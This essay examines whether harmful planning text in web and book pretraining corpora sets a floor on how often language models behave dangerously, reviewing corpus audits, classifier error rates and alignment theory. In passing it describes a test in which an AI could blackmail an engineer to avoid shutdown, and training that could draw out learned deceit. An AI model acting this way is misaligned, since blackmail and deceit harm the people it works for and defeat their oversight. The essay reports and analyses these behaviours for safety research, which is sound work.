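# Harmful planning text in AI pretraining data, and whether it sets a minimum rate of dangerous behaviour

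## The argument that imitation inherits a minimum rate of harm

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers adjust billions of numerical settings to make it better at predicting how the documents in an enormous collection continue. Most of those documents come from the public web, so the collections include threats, manifestos, accounts of fraud and many thrillers. According to one argument in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing harm, a program that imitates such material keeps some tendency to act on it, however much its developers correct it afterwards. The training data would then set a minimum rate of dangerous behaviour.

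### From a corpus to an assistant

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages in which developers build these systems. Developers first gather and clean the text that makes up the pretraining corpus. During pretraining, the model learns to predict that text, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant.

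A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how the model receives a prompt, calculates what is likely to come next and produces a completion. During training, each prediction receives a penalty called the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is large when the model confidently predicts the wrong token and close to zero when it confidently predicts the right one.

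Suppose that in some corpus the words "she opened the drawer and took out a" are followed by "letter" seven times in ten and by "knife" three times in ten. A model that assigns these words probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent receives an average penalty of 0.61. The penalty rises to 0.76 if the model assigns 90 and 10 per cent, and to 1.39 if it assigns 99 and 1. The true proportions give the lowest possible average penalty. The avoidable part of the penalty (0.15 and 0.78 in the two worse cases) is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from those of the corpus. The calculation takes no account of the fact that a knife might be more harmful than a letter. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023) makes the general point that next-token prediction contains no explicit goals about how language should be used.

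The model writes by drawing a token at random according to its probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. If "knife" has a probability of 30%, the model will pick it about three times in ten. Developers can also adjust the draw to pick likely tokens more often, so the rate of any behaviour depends partly on a setting chosen after training.

Post-training has two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on examples of the output they want. In reinforcement learning, they reward some outputs and penalise others, which makes the rewarded kind more likely. The rewards may come from human ratings, or from automatic checks where an answer in mathematics or code is clearly right or wrong. Developers may then connect the model to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface. That makes it an agent, and some of its output can then trigger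 actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

### Where the text comes from

Much of the raw material comes from Common Crawl, a small Californian nonprofit that has fetched billions of web pages since 2008 and gives the archive away. Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a study for Mozilla, put the archive at more than 9.5 petabytes and found that at least 30 of 47 text-generating models published between 2019 and October 2023 used a filtered version of it. Common Crawl supplied more than 80 per cent of the tokens for GPT-3, the OpenAI model from which ChatGPT descends. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a more recent model with an openly documented corpus, still lists 4.51 trillion tokens of Common Crawl pages, 76.1 per cent of the pretraining mix.

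Common Crawl deliberately keeps hate speech in its archive and leaves filtering to users. Its director told Baack that any pages the organisation removed might be useful to somebody, such as a researcher measuring how common hate speech is in a given country. AI developers all filter the archive before training on it, but Baack judges the popular filters simplistic because they often target pornography or leftover page text such as menu items and let other problematic text through. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, likewise found hate speech and sexually explicit material in Common Crawl even after filtering.

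The archive is also not a fair sample of the web, let alone of human conduct. It over-represents English pages and sites that many others link to, and it omits most or all of sites such as Facebook and the *New York Times*, which block the crawler. The share of harmful text in a corpus therefore depends partly on crawling rules and filters, which developers can change.

### What counts as a harmful plan

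The argument about a minimum rate of harm concerns harmful planning content, which is text that sets out an aim to harm, coerce, defraud or manipulate someone, together with steps towards that aim, whether real or fictional. Hate speech may fall outside this definition because it need not contain a plan. The invented examples below show how both parts of the definition apply to similar kinds of text.

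| Kind of text | Example | Aim to harm? | Steps towards it? | Harmful planning content? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News report | "Two men robbed a jeweller's on Tuesday and fled by car." | Only as reported | No | No |
| Threat | "Pay by Friday or you will regret it." | Yes | No | No |
| Technical fact with dangerous uses | "Carbon monoxide has no smell." | No | No | No |
| Murder plot in a novel | A nephew resolves to kill his uncle for the house, invites him sailing and arranges an alibi. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
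| Fraudster's script | Notes tell a caller to pose as the victim's bank, cause alarm and press for a transfer. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A borderline case is a long court report that reconstructs a burglary from the first meeting to the getaway. It contains both an aim and steps, even if the reporter disapproves. The definition ignores the author's attitude because pretraining does not score it separately, and a villain's lines are tokens to predict like any others. Much of the theoretical literature uses a far wider definition. *Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024), for instance, counts any unintended behaviour as harmful, so a theorem about "harm" in that sense covers leaked information and false news as well as plots.

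### Tendency and ability

A fraudster's script could teach a model how the fraud works and that a certain sort of speaker commits it. Learning how the fraud works concerns capability, which is what a model can do. Learning what sort of speaker commits it bears on propensity, which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains as what a system tends to do.

Their method scores propensities differently from abilities. On an ordinary test of ability, more ability always means a better chance of success. On a test of propensity, each item has a lower and an upper bound on a scale from −3 to +3, and a system is expected to respond correctly only if its tendency lies between them. On some items, an adviser can therefore fail by being too cautious or too reckless, even if it has the necessary skill. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes such failures,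 in which a system has the ability but its tendency distorts the decision.

The claimed minimum rate concerns a model's propensity, or how often it behaves dangerously. Its capability determines how much damage each lapse can do. A model may be able to write a superb blackmail letter but do so only when a novelist asks for one, while another may attempt blackmail often and badly.

### The argument in four premises

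1. Pretraining corpora contain a share of harmful planning content greater than zero.
2. A model trained to imitate a corpus produces such content at a similar rate.
3. What the model produces as text carries over to what it does as an assistant or agent.
4. Post-training cannot bring the resulting rate to zero.

It follows that a system made this way has a minimum rate of harmful behaviour. The argument also implies that removing the text from the corpus would lower that minimum.

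Different authors have made different parts of this argument. The survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) comes close to making all of it. It attributes the unsafe behaviour of base models to the amount of undesirable content on the internet, finds that later fine-tuning is often not enough, and concludes that researchers should look for ways to change pretraining itself.

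Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. Audits of web corpora classify a few per cent of pages as harmful, though the harmful categories include much text that is not a plan.

Premise 2 rests on the log loss, because a model that minimises this loss matches the proportions of its corpus, including the proportion of harmful text. Su and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a model that has learned its corpus well will also mimic the harmful behaviour in it. However, they conclude only that such a model *can* produce harmful text. *The Alignment Problem in Context* similarly describes base models as liable to produce toxic output. Both claims are weaker than the argument needs, because it depends on how often models produce such text.

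Premise 3 makes the largest inference. A model that can write a swindler's dialogue in a story won't necessarily swindle a customer, and the literature offers two explanations of how one could lead to the other. The first concerns the character the model plays. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) defines an "alignment prior" as the distribution of good and bad behaviour from which a base model draws when a prompt casts it in a particular role. If the corpus mostly shows AI systems behaving badly, a model cast as an AI assistant may behave badly too, an effect the paper calls self-fulfilling misalignment. On this account, a film synopsis about a murderous computer would affect an AI assistant's behaviour more than a safe-cracker's memoirs would, because the synopsis depicts an AI.

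The other proposed link is skill. *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit*, a forum essay, notes that sustained deceit is hard because the liar must invent plausible lies and keep them consistent. Reinforcement learning would be slow to discover this skill from scratch. But a base model has already learned it from millions of human examples, so if the rewards happen to favour a little dishonesty, training can draw on it. This mechanism is plausible, but it is weak support for the claim that the minimum rate of harm depends on how much deceit the corpus contains, because once a model has learned to deceive, it may matter little whether it learned from one page in a hundred or one in a thousand.

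Both views conflict with the assumption, which Tice and colleagues attribute to much work on post-training, that pretraining produces fairly neutral material for later stages to shape. Imitation can also support the opposite conclusion. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction.

Two arguments support premise 4, one from coverage and one from mathematics. The first is that developers cannot train a model on every situation it will meet. Writing about Anthropic's own models in *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) propose that where safety training leaves a gap, the model tends to fall back on its pretraining prior, the behaviour that pretraining alone would lead it to expect of a character in that position. In their example, a test gives an AI system the chance to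 blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. A model with no relevant safety training may treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continue it as such stories usually go.

The mathematical argument concerns how post-training changes probabilities. Dutt (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, examines methods that reshape a base model's output without removing anything from its support, the set of outputs with a probability above zero. Such a method could make an output a million times less likely, but its probability would still be above zero. Su and colleagues make a similar assumption in their framework, that safety training does not eliminate the harmful responses acquired in pretraining.

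Read strictly, though, this proves too little, because standard language models give every token some probability at every step. Even a model trained only on gardening manuals would have a positive, though negligible, chance of writing a ransom note. That minimum rate doesn't depend on harmful text in the training data, and no filter could remove it. Premise 4 is interesting only if it means that the surviving rate is large enough to notice and depends on what was in the corpus.

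Removing harmful text lowers the minimum rate of harm only to the extent that the text caused the behaviour. Filtering may also leave a model unable to understand bad behaviour, as one comment in the discussion under *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* warns.

### Three meanings of "floor"

The rate of harm sometimes means the rate over all of a model's output. Let h(x) be the probability that the model responds harmfully to a prompt x, and q(x) the share of all prompts that are x. The overall rate is the sum of q(x) × h(x) over every prompt. Suppose 99 per cent of prompts each carry a risk of 0.01 per cent, and the other 1 per cent, mostly openings of crime stories, each carry a risk of 20 per cent. The overall rate is then about 0.21 per cent, nearly all of it from that 1 per cent of prompts. A business whose customers only ask about invoices would see a rate closer to 0.01 per cent from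 the same model.

A floor can also be defined for a single prompt x, as the rate h(x). This rate depends less on the corpus as a whole than on the documents that resemble the prompt. If every text that begins like a ransom note continues like one, deleting half of the ransom notes halves their share of the corpus but leaves a perfect imitator just as likely to complete a note when given its opening. The extreme case is the worst prompt anyone can find. Wolf (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves within a formal framework that if a model has any finite probability of showing a behaviour, some prompt can bring it out, with a probability that grows with the prompt's length. The rate in everyday use could still be very low. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes itself as a study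 of average behaviour and treats eliminating bad behaviour in the worst case as a later step.

Premise 4 requires the third meaning, a rate that survives post-training. This may be an overall rate or a rate for one prompt, but either way it depends on which methods are considered. The weakest claim is that no developer has yet got below the rate, which experiments on particular models can support. A stronger claim is that no method that merely reweights the base model's output can get below it. Dutt's framework addresses this claim for reweighting combined with safety filters that have limited computing power. The strongest claim is that no method at all can get below the rate, which would have to cover training methods that nobody has invented.

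## What audits of web corpora found

The first premise, that pretraining corpora contain some harmful planning content, is true if they contain even one such document. The rate a model could inherit depends on how many there are. Auditors can't read billions of pages, so they search for telltale words or sort a sample with a classifier, a program that assigns text to categories. Both methods make mistakes, and when the pages sought are rare, a small error rate can badly distort the count.

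### Early counts of hate speech and pornography

In an early audit, Luccioni and Viviano examined a crawl of 2.6 billion pages from late 2020. They sampled 1 per cent of its files at random, filtered the pages by language, and searched the remaining 5.8 million for hate speech in three ways. A neural network trained on social media posts flagged 5.24 per cent of the pages, a simpler statistical model flagged 4.02 per cent, and a list of hateful words and phrases flagged 6.38 per cent. They used only a word list to look for sexually explicit pages, and 2.36 per cent of pages contained at least one of its terms.

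The three hate-speech figures agree less than they seem to, because the methods caught partly different pages. The word list found racial slurs, while the statistical model also picked up debates about racial supremacy. Many of the neural network's hits were pornographic pages that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups. The word-list figure also depends on how many listed terms a page must contain to be counted. Luccioni and Viviano required at least three, because such lists raise many false alarms. Requiring only one would have given 17.78 per cent, and requiring ten would have given 1.16 per cent.

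They also tested a common quality filter, which scores each page by how well a language model trained on good text, such as Wikipedia, predicts it. Pages with three or more sexual terms made up 3.11 per cent of the worst-scoring third of the sample and 0.42 per cent of the best. Hate speech was about equally common in both, with the neural network flagging 5.66 per cent of the worst third and 5.77 per cent of the best. The filter removes badly written pages, but a good deal of hateful text is evidently written well enough to pass.

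### Three million pages sorted by intent

A word list cannot distinguish a page that encourages suicide from one meant to prevent it. In *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025), Mendu, Yenala and colleagues at Microsoft tried to separate the two. They took a million pages from each of three sources: Common Crawl; C4, Google's cleaned version of it; and FineWeb, a larger and more recent cleaned version from Hugging Face. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni, with a detailed prompt, to label every page in five categories of harm. Text is "toxic" if it promotes or enables the harm, "topical" if it reports on or discusses it, and "safe" otherwise.

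| Category | Topical text, for example | Toxic text, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | Histories of riots, criticism of violent ideologies | Promotion of ethnic hatred, endorsement of terrorism, harassment campaigns |
| Ideological harm | Analysis of conspiracy theories, studies of bias | Health disinformation, radicalising material, pseudoscience |
| Sexual content | Clinical sexual health advice, artistic nudity | Graphic exploitation, approval of non-consensual acts |
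| Illegal activities | Cybersecurity advice, debate on drug policy | Guides to financial fraud, promotion of darknet markets, methods for exposing private data |
| Self-inflicted harm | Recovery programmes, clinical guidelines | Romanticised suicide, pro-anorexia communities, instructions for substance abuse |

The results, as percentages of the pages in each corpus, were these:

| Category | Toxic, Common Crawl | Toxic, C4 | Toxic, FineWeb | Topical, Common Crawl | Topical, C4 | Topical, FineWeb |
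|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Ideological harm | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Sexual content | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Illegal activities | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| All categories | 4.1 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 10.6 |

A page can contain several kinds of harm, which helps explain why the toxic categories add up to slightly more than the toxic totals.

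More than half of the toxic pages in the raw crawl are sexual. The categories closest to harmful planning content are much smaller. Toxic pages about illegal activities make up 0.7 to 0.9 per cent of each corpus, and toxic pages about hate and violence make up 0.2 or 0.3 per cent. Of the pages about illegal activities, 47 per cent concern smuggling, 33 per cent concern hacking, and about a fifth concern everything else, including fraud.

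FineWeb is filtered, yet its toxic share is almost as high as that of raw Common Crawl. The filtering reduced toxic sexual content from 2.2 to 0.9 per cent, but FineWeb has a higher toxic share than Common Crawl in the other four categories. The difference is largest for self-inflicted harm, at 1.6 against 0.9 per cent. Without the sexual category, the toxic labels sum to 2.1 per cent in Common Crawl, 1.9 per cent in C4 and 3.4 per cent in FineWeb.

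Part of the explanation is that both cleaned corpora rely on lists of sexual and hateful words, and a page that recommends starvation diets may contain none of them. The other part is that removing harmless pages raises the toxic share of those that remain. Mendu and colleagues found that Common Crawl contains more shopping sites, which the quality filters behind C4 and FineWeb remove, while the cleaned corpora contain more pages on news, health and law. If a crawl of 1,000 pages has 20 toxic ones and a filter deletes 400 harmless shopping pages, the toxic share rises from 2 to 3.3 per cent. Training on the filtered corpus would therefore expose a model to toxic text more often.

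### Counting phrases

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every new dataset come with a "Data Safety Report Card". The card shows how a sample of the data scores on a safety scale from 0 to 5, and how often certain phrases occur per million tokens of the corpus. The phrases are grouped into 14 categories, such as violent crime, weapons and elections.

The scale measures how suitable a text is for the general public. Text with a score of 0 suits any audience. A score of 3 covers stereotypes and brief mentions of crime. A score of 4 covers encouragement of violence, but also strong profanity, conspiracy theories and detailed medical or financial advice that could do harm. A score of 5 covers violent threats and instructions for illegal acts. Even an exact count of pages scoring 4 or 5 would therefore include many that contain no planning.

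The phrase lists come closer to a separate count of scams and attacks. The list for non-violent crime includes "phishing attack", "credit card fraud" and "blackmail attempt", and the list for violent crime includes "kidnap victim" and "attack civilians". But "phishing attack" is likely to appear in a bank's warning to its customers and unlikely to appear in a real phishing email. Similarly, the list for suicide and self-harm includes "suicide hotline", which is likely to appear in text offering help.

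Maini and colleagues also compared several detectors with labels from a version of GPT-4. A profanity checker of the kind used to clean an older corpus found only 3 per cent of the pages that scored 1 or higher, and 9 per cent of those that scored 3 or higher. Small language models scored some harmless pages too high. One gave an article about a student's robotic sunglasses a 4 for self-harm and radiation exposure, and another gave a page of Christmas worksheets a 3 for illegal activity. The team's final scorer runs two classifiers and keeps the higher score, to let as little unsafe text through as possible. This is sensible for cleaning data, but it inflates any estimate of how much unsafe text there is.

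Unlike labelled samples, phrase searches can cover a whole corpus. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, argue that samples may miss rare but significant clusters of toxic pages. They built a search index over 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German text from FineWeb-2, the multilingual counterpart of FineWeb, and most searches take milliseconds. They are right about clusters, since a random sample of a million pages from a corpus of ten billion would probably include none of a cluster of 1,000. This matters little for estimating totals, because the same sample would measure an overall share of 4.1 per cent to within about 0.04 percentage points, leaving labelling errors aside.

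Search hits are a poor measure of harm because the same phrase can appear in harmful and harmless pages. The top results for a rude German phrase meaning "shut your trap" include a joke encyclopedia and a shop selling a mug with the phrase on it. A search of an English sample for "vaccines cause autism" returns pages that assert the claim, pages that refute it and news of court rulings against it.

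Some of the same researchers later indexed 8.6 trillion tokens from the openly documented training data of Apertus, a Swiss language model. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 1.2 billion English documents contain at least one term from a dictionary of slurs and other abusive language. A list of obscene words matches 662 million English documents, and a list of chemical weapons and their ingredients matches 3 million. The most frequent obscene terms are "sex", "sexual" and "sexually", and the chemical list includes glycerine, an ingredient of soap. The researchers note that most of the frequent terms are general words, and that removing them would badly damage the model.

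They deliberately report counts instead of shares, because earlier research suggests that what a model memorises depends on how often that information appears in its training data. This is a good reason to use counts when the concern is capability, since fifty copies of a recipe for nerve gas may be enough to teach it to a model, however large the rest of the corpus is. The share matters more when the concern is a model's propensity to behave dangerously.

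The technical report *Apertus* (2025) describes how the model's developers scored documents for toxicity and removed the top 5 per cent in each language. The developers chose this cutoff and would have removed the same share from a corpus with very little toxic text, so the figure does not measure how much of the corpus was toxic.

### Chinese corpora, and how far the figures move

Mendu and colleagues covered only English pages. An August 2026 audit of Chinese text, *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), gives some idea of how much the contents of a web corpus can vary. It measures something different, which the researchers call pollution, meaning text from pornographic, gambling, gaming and video sites, along with meaningless fragments. They sampled each corpus and used a program to find the strings of characters that recur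 most often. A language model then sorted the strings into categories with the help of web searches, and the researchers added up how often each category occurred.

In 11 open Chinese corpora, the polluted share ranged from 0.5 per cent in WuDao, a curated collection, to 83.4 per cent in OSCAR, which comes from Common Crawl. In the Chinese part of Common Crawl, the share was 62.9 per cent in 2023, 34.8 per cent in 2024 and 79.5 per cent in 2026. Pornography caused most of these swings. Gambling fell from 5.3 per cent in 2021 to 0.2 per cent in 2026, which Zhang and colleagues think is consistent with stricter law enforcement.

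These figures count only strings of three or more Chinese characters, so they are not shares of pages. Most ordinary Chinese words are shorter than that, which gives the repeated slogans of spam sites a heavy weight. The figures also don't measure harmful text. Zhang and colleagues leave toxicity out because it depends on whole sentences, and a casino advertisement does not contain a plan to harm anyone. The audit does show that a figure for one corpus in one year is a poor guide to another. The English figures of 2 to 4 per cent may be just as sensitive to the date of the crawl and the choice of filters.

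### What labelling errors do to the count

Mendu and colleagues tested their labeller on 491 pages that two in-house experts had labelled by hand. The labeller, GPT-4 Omni with the team's prompt, had a precision of 0.87, meaning that 87% of the pages it flagged were toxic, and a recall of 0.79, meaning that it flagged 79% of the toxic pages.

These figures imply a third one, the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless pages that the labeller wrongly flags. The experts gave 167 toxic labels. If each belongs to a different page, the calculation runs as follows:

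1. The labeller correctly flags 0.79 × 167, or about 132 pages.
2. Since these are 87 per cent of everything it flags, it flags about 152 pages in all.
3. About 20 of the flagged pages are therefore not toxic.
4. The test set contains 491 − 167 = 324 pages that are not toxic, and 20 out of 324 is about 6 per cent.

A labeller with this false-positive rate would flag 6 per cent of a corpus that contained no toxic pages. The labeller flagged only 4.1, 2.1 and 3.9 per cent of the three real corpora, with the lowest figure in C4. Its false-positive rate on ordinary web pages must therefore be well below 6 per cent, so the 6 per cent rate does not show that errors account for every page it flagged.

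The reason is how the team chose the test pages. They first ran a deliberately broad prompt over a million Common Crawl pages and kept about 50,000 with even a remote connection to one of the harms. From these they drew pages on every topic in the taxonomy, and added some unrelated pages for variety. The test set is therefore full of borderline cases, such as news reports that quote a hateful speech, and Mendu and colleagues say such reports cause many of the labeller's mistakes. Most web pages are not borderline, and pages such as cake recipes are easy to label correctly.

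In a second test, on 1,680 short texts that OpenAI had published for testing moderation tools, the same labeller had a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.91. The same calculation gives a false-positive rate of 16 per cent, which shows how much the rate depends on the material.

So the test set does not refute the prevalence figures, but it cannot confirm them either. If p is the true share of toxic pages, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, the labeller flags a share of r × p + f × (1 − p). Solving for p gives (flagged share − f) ÷ (r − f). With a recall of 0.79, the true shares would be:

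| False-positive rate on ordinary pages | Common Crawl (4.1% flagged) | C4 (2.1% flagged) | FineWeb (3.9% flagged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.2% | 2.7% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 4.0% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 3% | 1.4% | impossible | 1.2% |
| 4% | 0.1% | impossible | impossible |

If the unmeasured error rate changes by one percentage point, the estimated toxic share of Common Crawl changes by more than one point. The true share could be 5 per cent or a small fraction of 1 per cent.

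Recall may also differ at web scale, because toxic pages that the broad first prompt missed had little chance of entering the test. The broad prompt kept only about 5 per cent of its million pages, while the later audit labelled 7.5 per cent of Common Crawl pages as toxic or topical. Unless the two samples differed a good deal, either the broad prompt missed many relevant pages or the later one flagged many irrelevant ones.

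Mendu and colleagues also say they refined their prompt to improve its results on this test set, so the published accuracy may be too high. The labels depend on the model that applies the prompt. Recall fell to 0.55 when Google's Gemini 2 Flash replaced GPT-4 Omni, and to 0.23 with the smaller Gemma 2.

The comparison between FineWeb and the raw crawl is less reliable than the totals. Over half of FineWeb's excess in the non-sexual categories comes from self-inflicted harm, where the labeller's precision was 0.59. The test set contained 12 toxic pages of this kind. The labeller found 10 of them and wrongly flagged about 7 other pages. If it mislabels advice about eating disorders as encouragement of them, a corpus with more health pages will look more toxic than it is.

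Researchers could remove part of this uncertainty by reading a random sample of 500 of the roughly 41,000 pages that the labeller flagged among the million from Common Crawl. That would estimate its precision at web scale to within about four percentage points. Measuring recall would take far more reading, because the missed pages are scattered among the roughly 959,000 that the labeller did not flag.

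### Shares of pages and shares of tokens

Mendu and colleagues measure the share of pages that are harmful, but a language model is trained on tokens, and the harmful share of tokens can be very different. Suppose 40 pages in a corpus of 1,000 are harmful and the other 960 have 1,000 tokens each. The harmful pages are 4 per cent of all pages. They contain about 1 per cent of the tokens if they are forum posts of 250 tokens each, and about 14 per cent if they are stories of 4,000 tokens each.

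A long recipe page with one vicious comment also counts as a whole toxic page, although nearly all of its tokens are harmless. Longer pages are more likely to be flagged this way because they are more likely to contain three words from a list, and because some classifiers split a page into pieces and give the whole page the score of its worst piece. One of the two classifiers behind the Data Safety Report Card does this.

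Developers change the proportions again when they mix the training data. Part of the data behind Apertus includes up to eight copies of documents that its makers judged to be high quality. The second group of index builders found that about 68 per cent of the documents in one large European portion of this data were duplicates. A harmful document that passed the quality test could therefore appear eight times in training, while an audit of distinct pages would count it once.

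### From toxic pages to harmful plans

Even a perfect count of toxic pages would not measure how much harmful planning text a corpus contains. Mendu and colleagues label a page by its topic and by whether it promotes a harm or merely discusses it, whereas a harmful plan needs an aim and steps towards it. Most pornography and much hate speech contain no plan. A thriller about a kidnapping can contain one, but it promotes no crime, so the labeller may well class it as topical or safe. A website that poses as a bank to steal passwords may look innocent, and none of these audits has a separate category for manipulation.

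A narrow estimate of planning text on the web would count only the toxic pages on illegal activities and on hate and violence, which make up about 1.0 per cent of Common Crawl, 1.0 per cent of C4 and 1.2 per cent of FineWeb. A wide estimate would count every toxic and topical page, because a long crime report can set out a plan in full, and would give 7.5, 8.9 and 14.5 per cent respectively. Both estimates include many pages without a plan, the wide one far more, so they give only a loose upper range. They are not a strict ceiling, because some fiction and well-disguised fraud may have been labelled safe.

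The true share could be much lower than any of these figures and still amount to a lot of text. Suppose one in ten of the pages in the narrow estimate contains a harmful plan, so that such pages make up about 0.1 per cent of the corpus. If they were of average length, they would account for about 4.5 billion of the 4.51 trillion Common Crawl tokens in Olmo 3's training mix, roughly as much text as 45,000 novels.

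## Fiction in the corpora, and what a model can learn from a villain

The audits of toxic text don't show how much of the harmful planning in a corpus is fictional, because their labels can classify a thriller as harmless. A novelist who describes a murder is not proposing one, and the audits also can't show what a model learns from fiction of this kind.

### How much of the web is fiction

In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text with WebOrganizer, which assigns each page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, meaning the kind of text it is. They had large language models label about a million pages, then trained small classifiers on those labels to categorise the whole corpus.

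Creative writing accounts for 1.9 per cent of the tokens. This format includes poems and song lyrics as well as short stories and chapters of novels, so the share of prose fiction must be lower. But it excludes film transcripts, which are a separate format, and the many reviews that retell a plot.

The topic called literature is larger, at 4.9 per cent, but it consists of subjects such as literary criticism, linguistics and philosophy. WebOrganizer files stories by subject, so its labelling instructions place a book excerpt about a first date under social life. A detective story would go under crime and law, which makes up 3.1 per cent of the corpus and also includes pages about real policing. A novel about an embezzler would probably go under finance and business, where WebOrganizer puts financial crime.

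Crime fiction therefore has no category of its own. If creative writing were as likely as any other text to concern crime and law, crime stories would make up 3.1 per cent of 1.9 per cent, or about 0.06 per cent of the tokens. In this corpus that is about 120 million tokens, the length of 1,200 novels. Wettig and colleagues found that topic and format are close to independent overall, but this may not hold for a particular pair, and creative writing is probably about crime more often than the average web page is.

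Labelling errors matter here as they did for toxic pages. The format classifier agreed with the large model on 91.8 per cent of the pages where the large model was confident. If the classifier mislabelled 1 per cent of the other text as creative writing, these errors would make up half of the category.

The shares also depend on which quality filter a developer uses. Wettig and colleagues applied two popular filters to the same corpus and kept the 30 billion tokens that each scored highest. The FineWeb-Edu filter favours educational pages, while the DCLM filter favours text that resembles a reference set of mostly chatbot conversations.

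| Category | Whole corpus (%) | After FineWeb-Edu (%) | After DCLM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing (format) | 1.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
| Literature (topic) | 4.9 | 5.9 | 7.7 |
| Crime and law (topic) | 3.1 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Entertainment (topic) | 8.1 | 1.6 | 8.8 |

A developer who picks the DCLM filter over FineWeb-Edu will train on about four times as much creative writing, perhaps without having thought about fiction.

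### Violence in fan fiction

Authors' warnings about their own work give another measure. Archive of Our Own, a site for fan fiction (amateur writing based on existing novels, films or cartoons), lets authors warn readers of four kinds of content, including graphic violence. For *Trigger Warnings*, Wolska, Schröder and colleagues (2022) crawled 7,866,512 works from the site and found the violence warning on 571,525 of them, or 7.3 per cent.

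The true share of violent stories is unknown because authors may choose not to use the warnings. A warning also applies to a whole work, even if the violence in it is brief. Most importantly, the warning concerns gore rather than planning, so it may appear on a story with a battle scene in which nobody plots anything, but it will not appear on one about a patient swindler who sheds no blood.

Wolska and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the warning from the text. In the harder version of their test, where one story in five carried the warning, the best classifier found 77 per cent of those stories, but 38 per cent of the stories it flagged had no warning. If its error rates were the same across the whole archive, where warnings are rarer, about two in three of its flags would be wrong. The real share would probably be higher, because the researchers deliberately picked stories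 that were easy to tell apart. It would be hard to count violent fiction in a web corpus with such a classifier.

### Books

Books supply longer and more elaborate plots. *Data, Data Everywhere* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024) describes a training collection at NVIDIA in which books provide 35 billion of about 1,219 billion English tokens, or 2.9 per cent. Most of the book tokens (25.1 billion) come from a set called Books3. The figures do not separate novels from non-fiction.

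Developers can give books a larger share of training than they have in the corpus. In NVIDIA's tests on English, the best-performing method spread training as evenly as possible over the sources without repeating any text. If a developer used every book once in a run as long as those tests, 300 billion tokens, books would rise to about 12 per cent of the training data.

*Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021) reports the genres in BookCorpus, an older collection that OpenAI used for its first GPT model. BookCorpus holds 7,185 different self-published books, some of them more than once. Romance makes up 26.1 per cent of the entries, fantasy 13.6 per cent and vampire stories 5.4 per cent, with some overlap between genres. Most leading developers do not disclose how they build their training sets, as Parmar and colleagues point out, so outsiders can't give comparable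 figures for the newest models.

### How many characters are villains

Even an exact count of novels would not show how many of their characters plot harm. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label 54,591 portrayals of characters in 23,191 scenes. Villains, defined as malicious characters who actively seek to harm others or cause chaos, made up 2.6 per cent of the portrayals, or about 1,400. At most about 6 per cent of the scenes therefore contain a villain.

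A further 27.5 per cent were egoists, self-serving and manipulative characters who need not be malicious. Many of them presumably have harmful plans too, since a nephew can lie his way into an inheritance without malice. The scenes come from a dataset made for role-play, and the researchers removed those with too little background, so they are not a random sample of fiction. Still, they suggest that selfishness is far more common in stories than outright villainy.

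### Author, narrator and character

In *Hansel and Gretel*, a witch plans to eat two children, and Gretel kills her by pushing her into an oven. The narrator calls the witch ungodly and plainly thinks she deserved it. The Brothers Grimm, who published the tale, were telling a story and not recommending either act. A count of harmful planning content would include the tale as one document, without distinguishing the witch's plan from the narrator's judgement or the Grimms' purpose.

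A model that confused these levels would predict badly. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, gives an example written by a base model. In the story, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself, and he protects his chances by giving her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model had to represent what Linda believes, what David wants and what sort of story the implied author is telling.

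From such a story, the model learns that when a man like David appears in a story of this kind, a small betrayal is likely to come next. Whether that adds to the rate of harm therefore depends on how often, in ordinary use, the model writes the part of someone like David.

### One model, many characters

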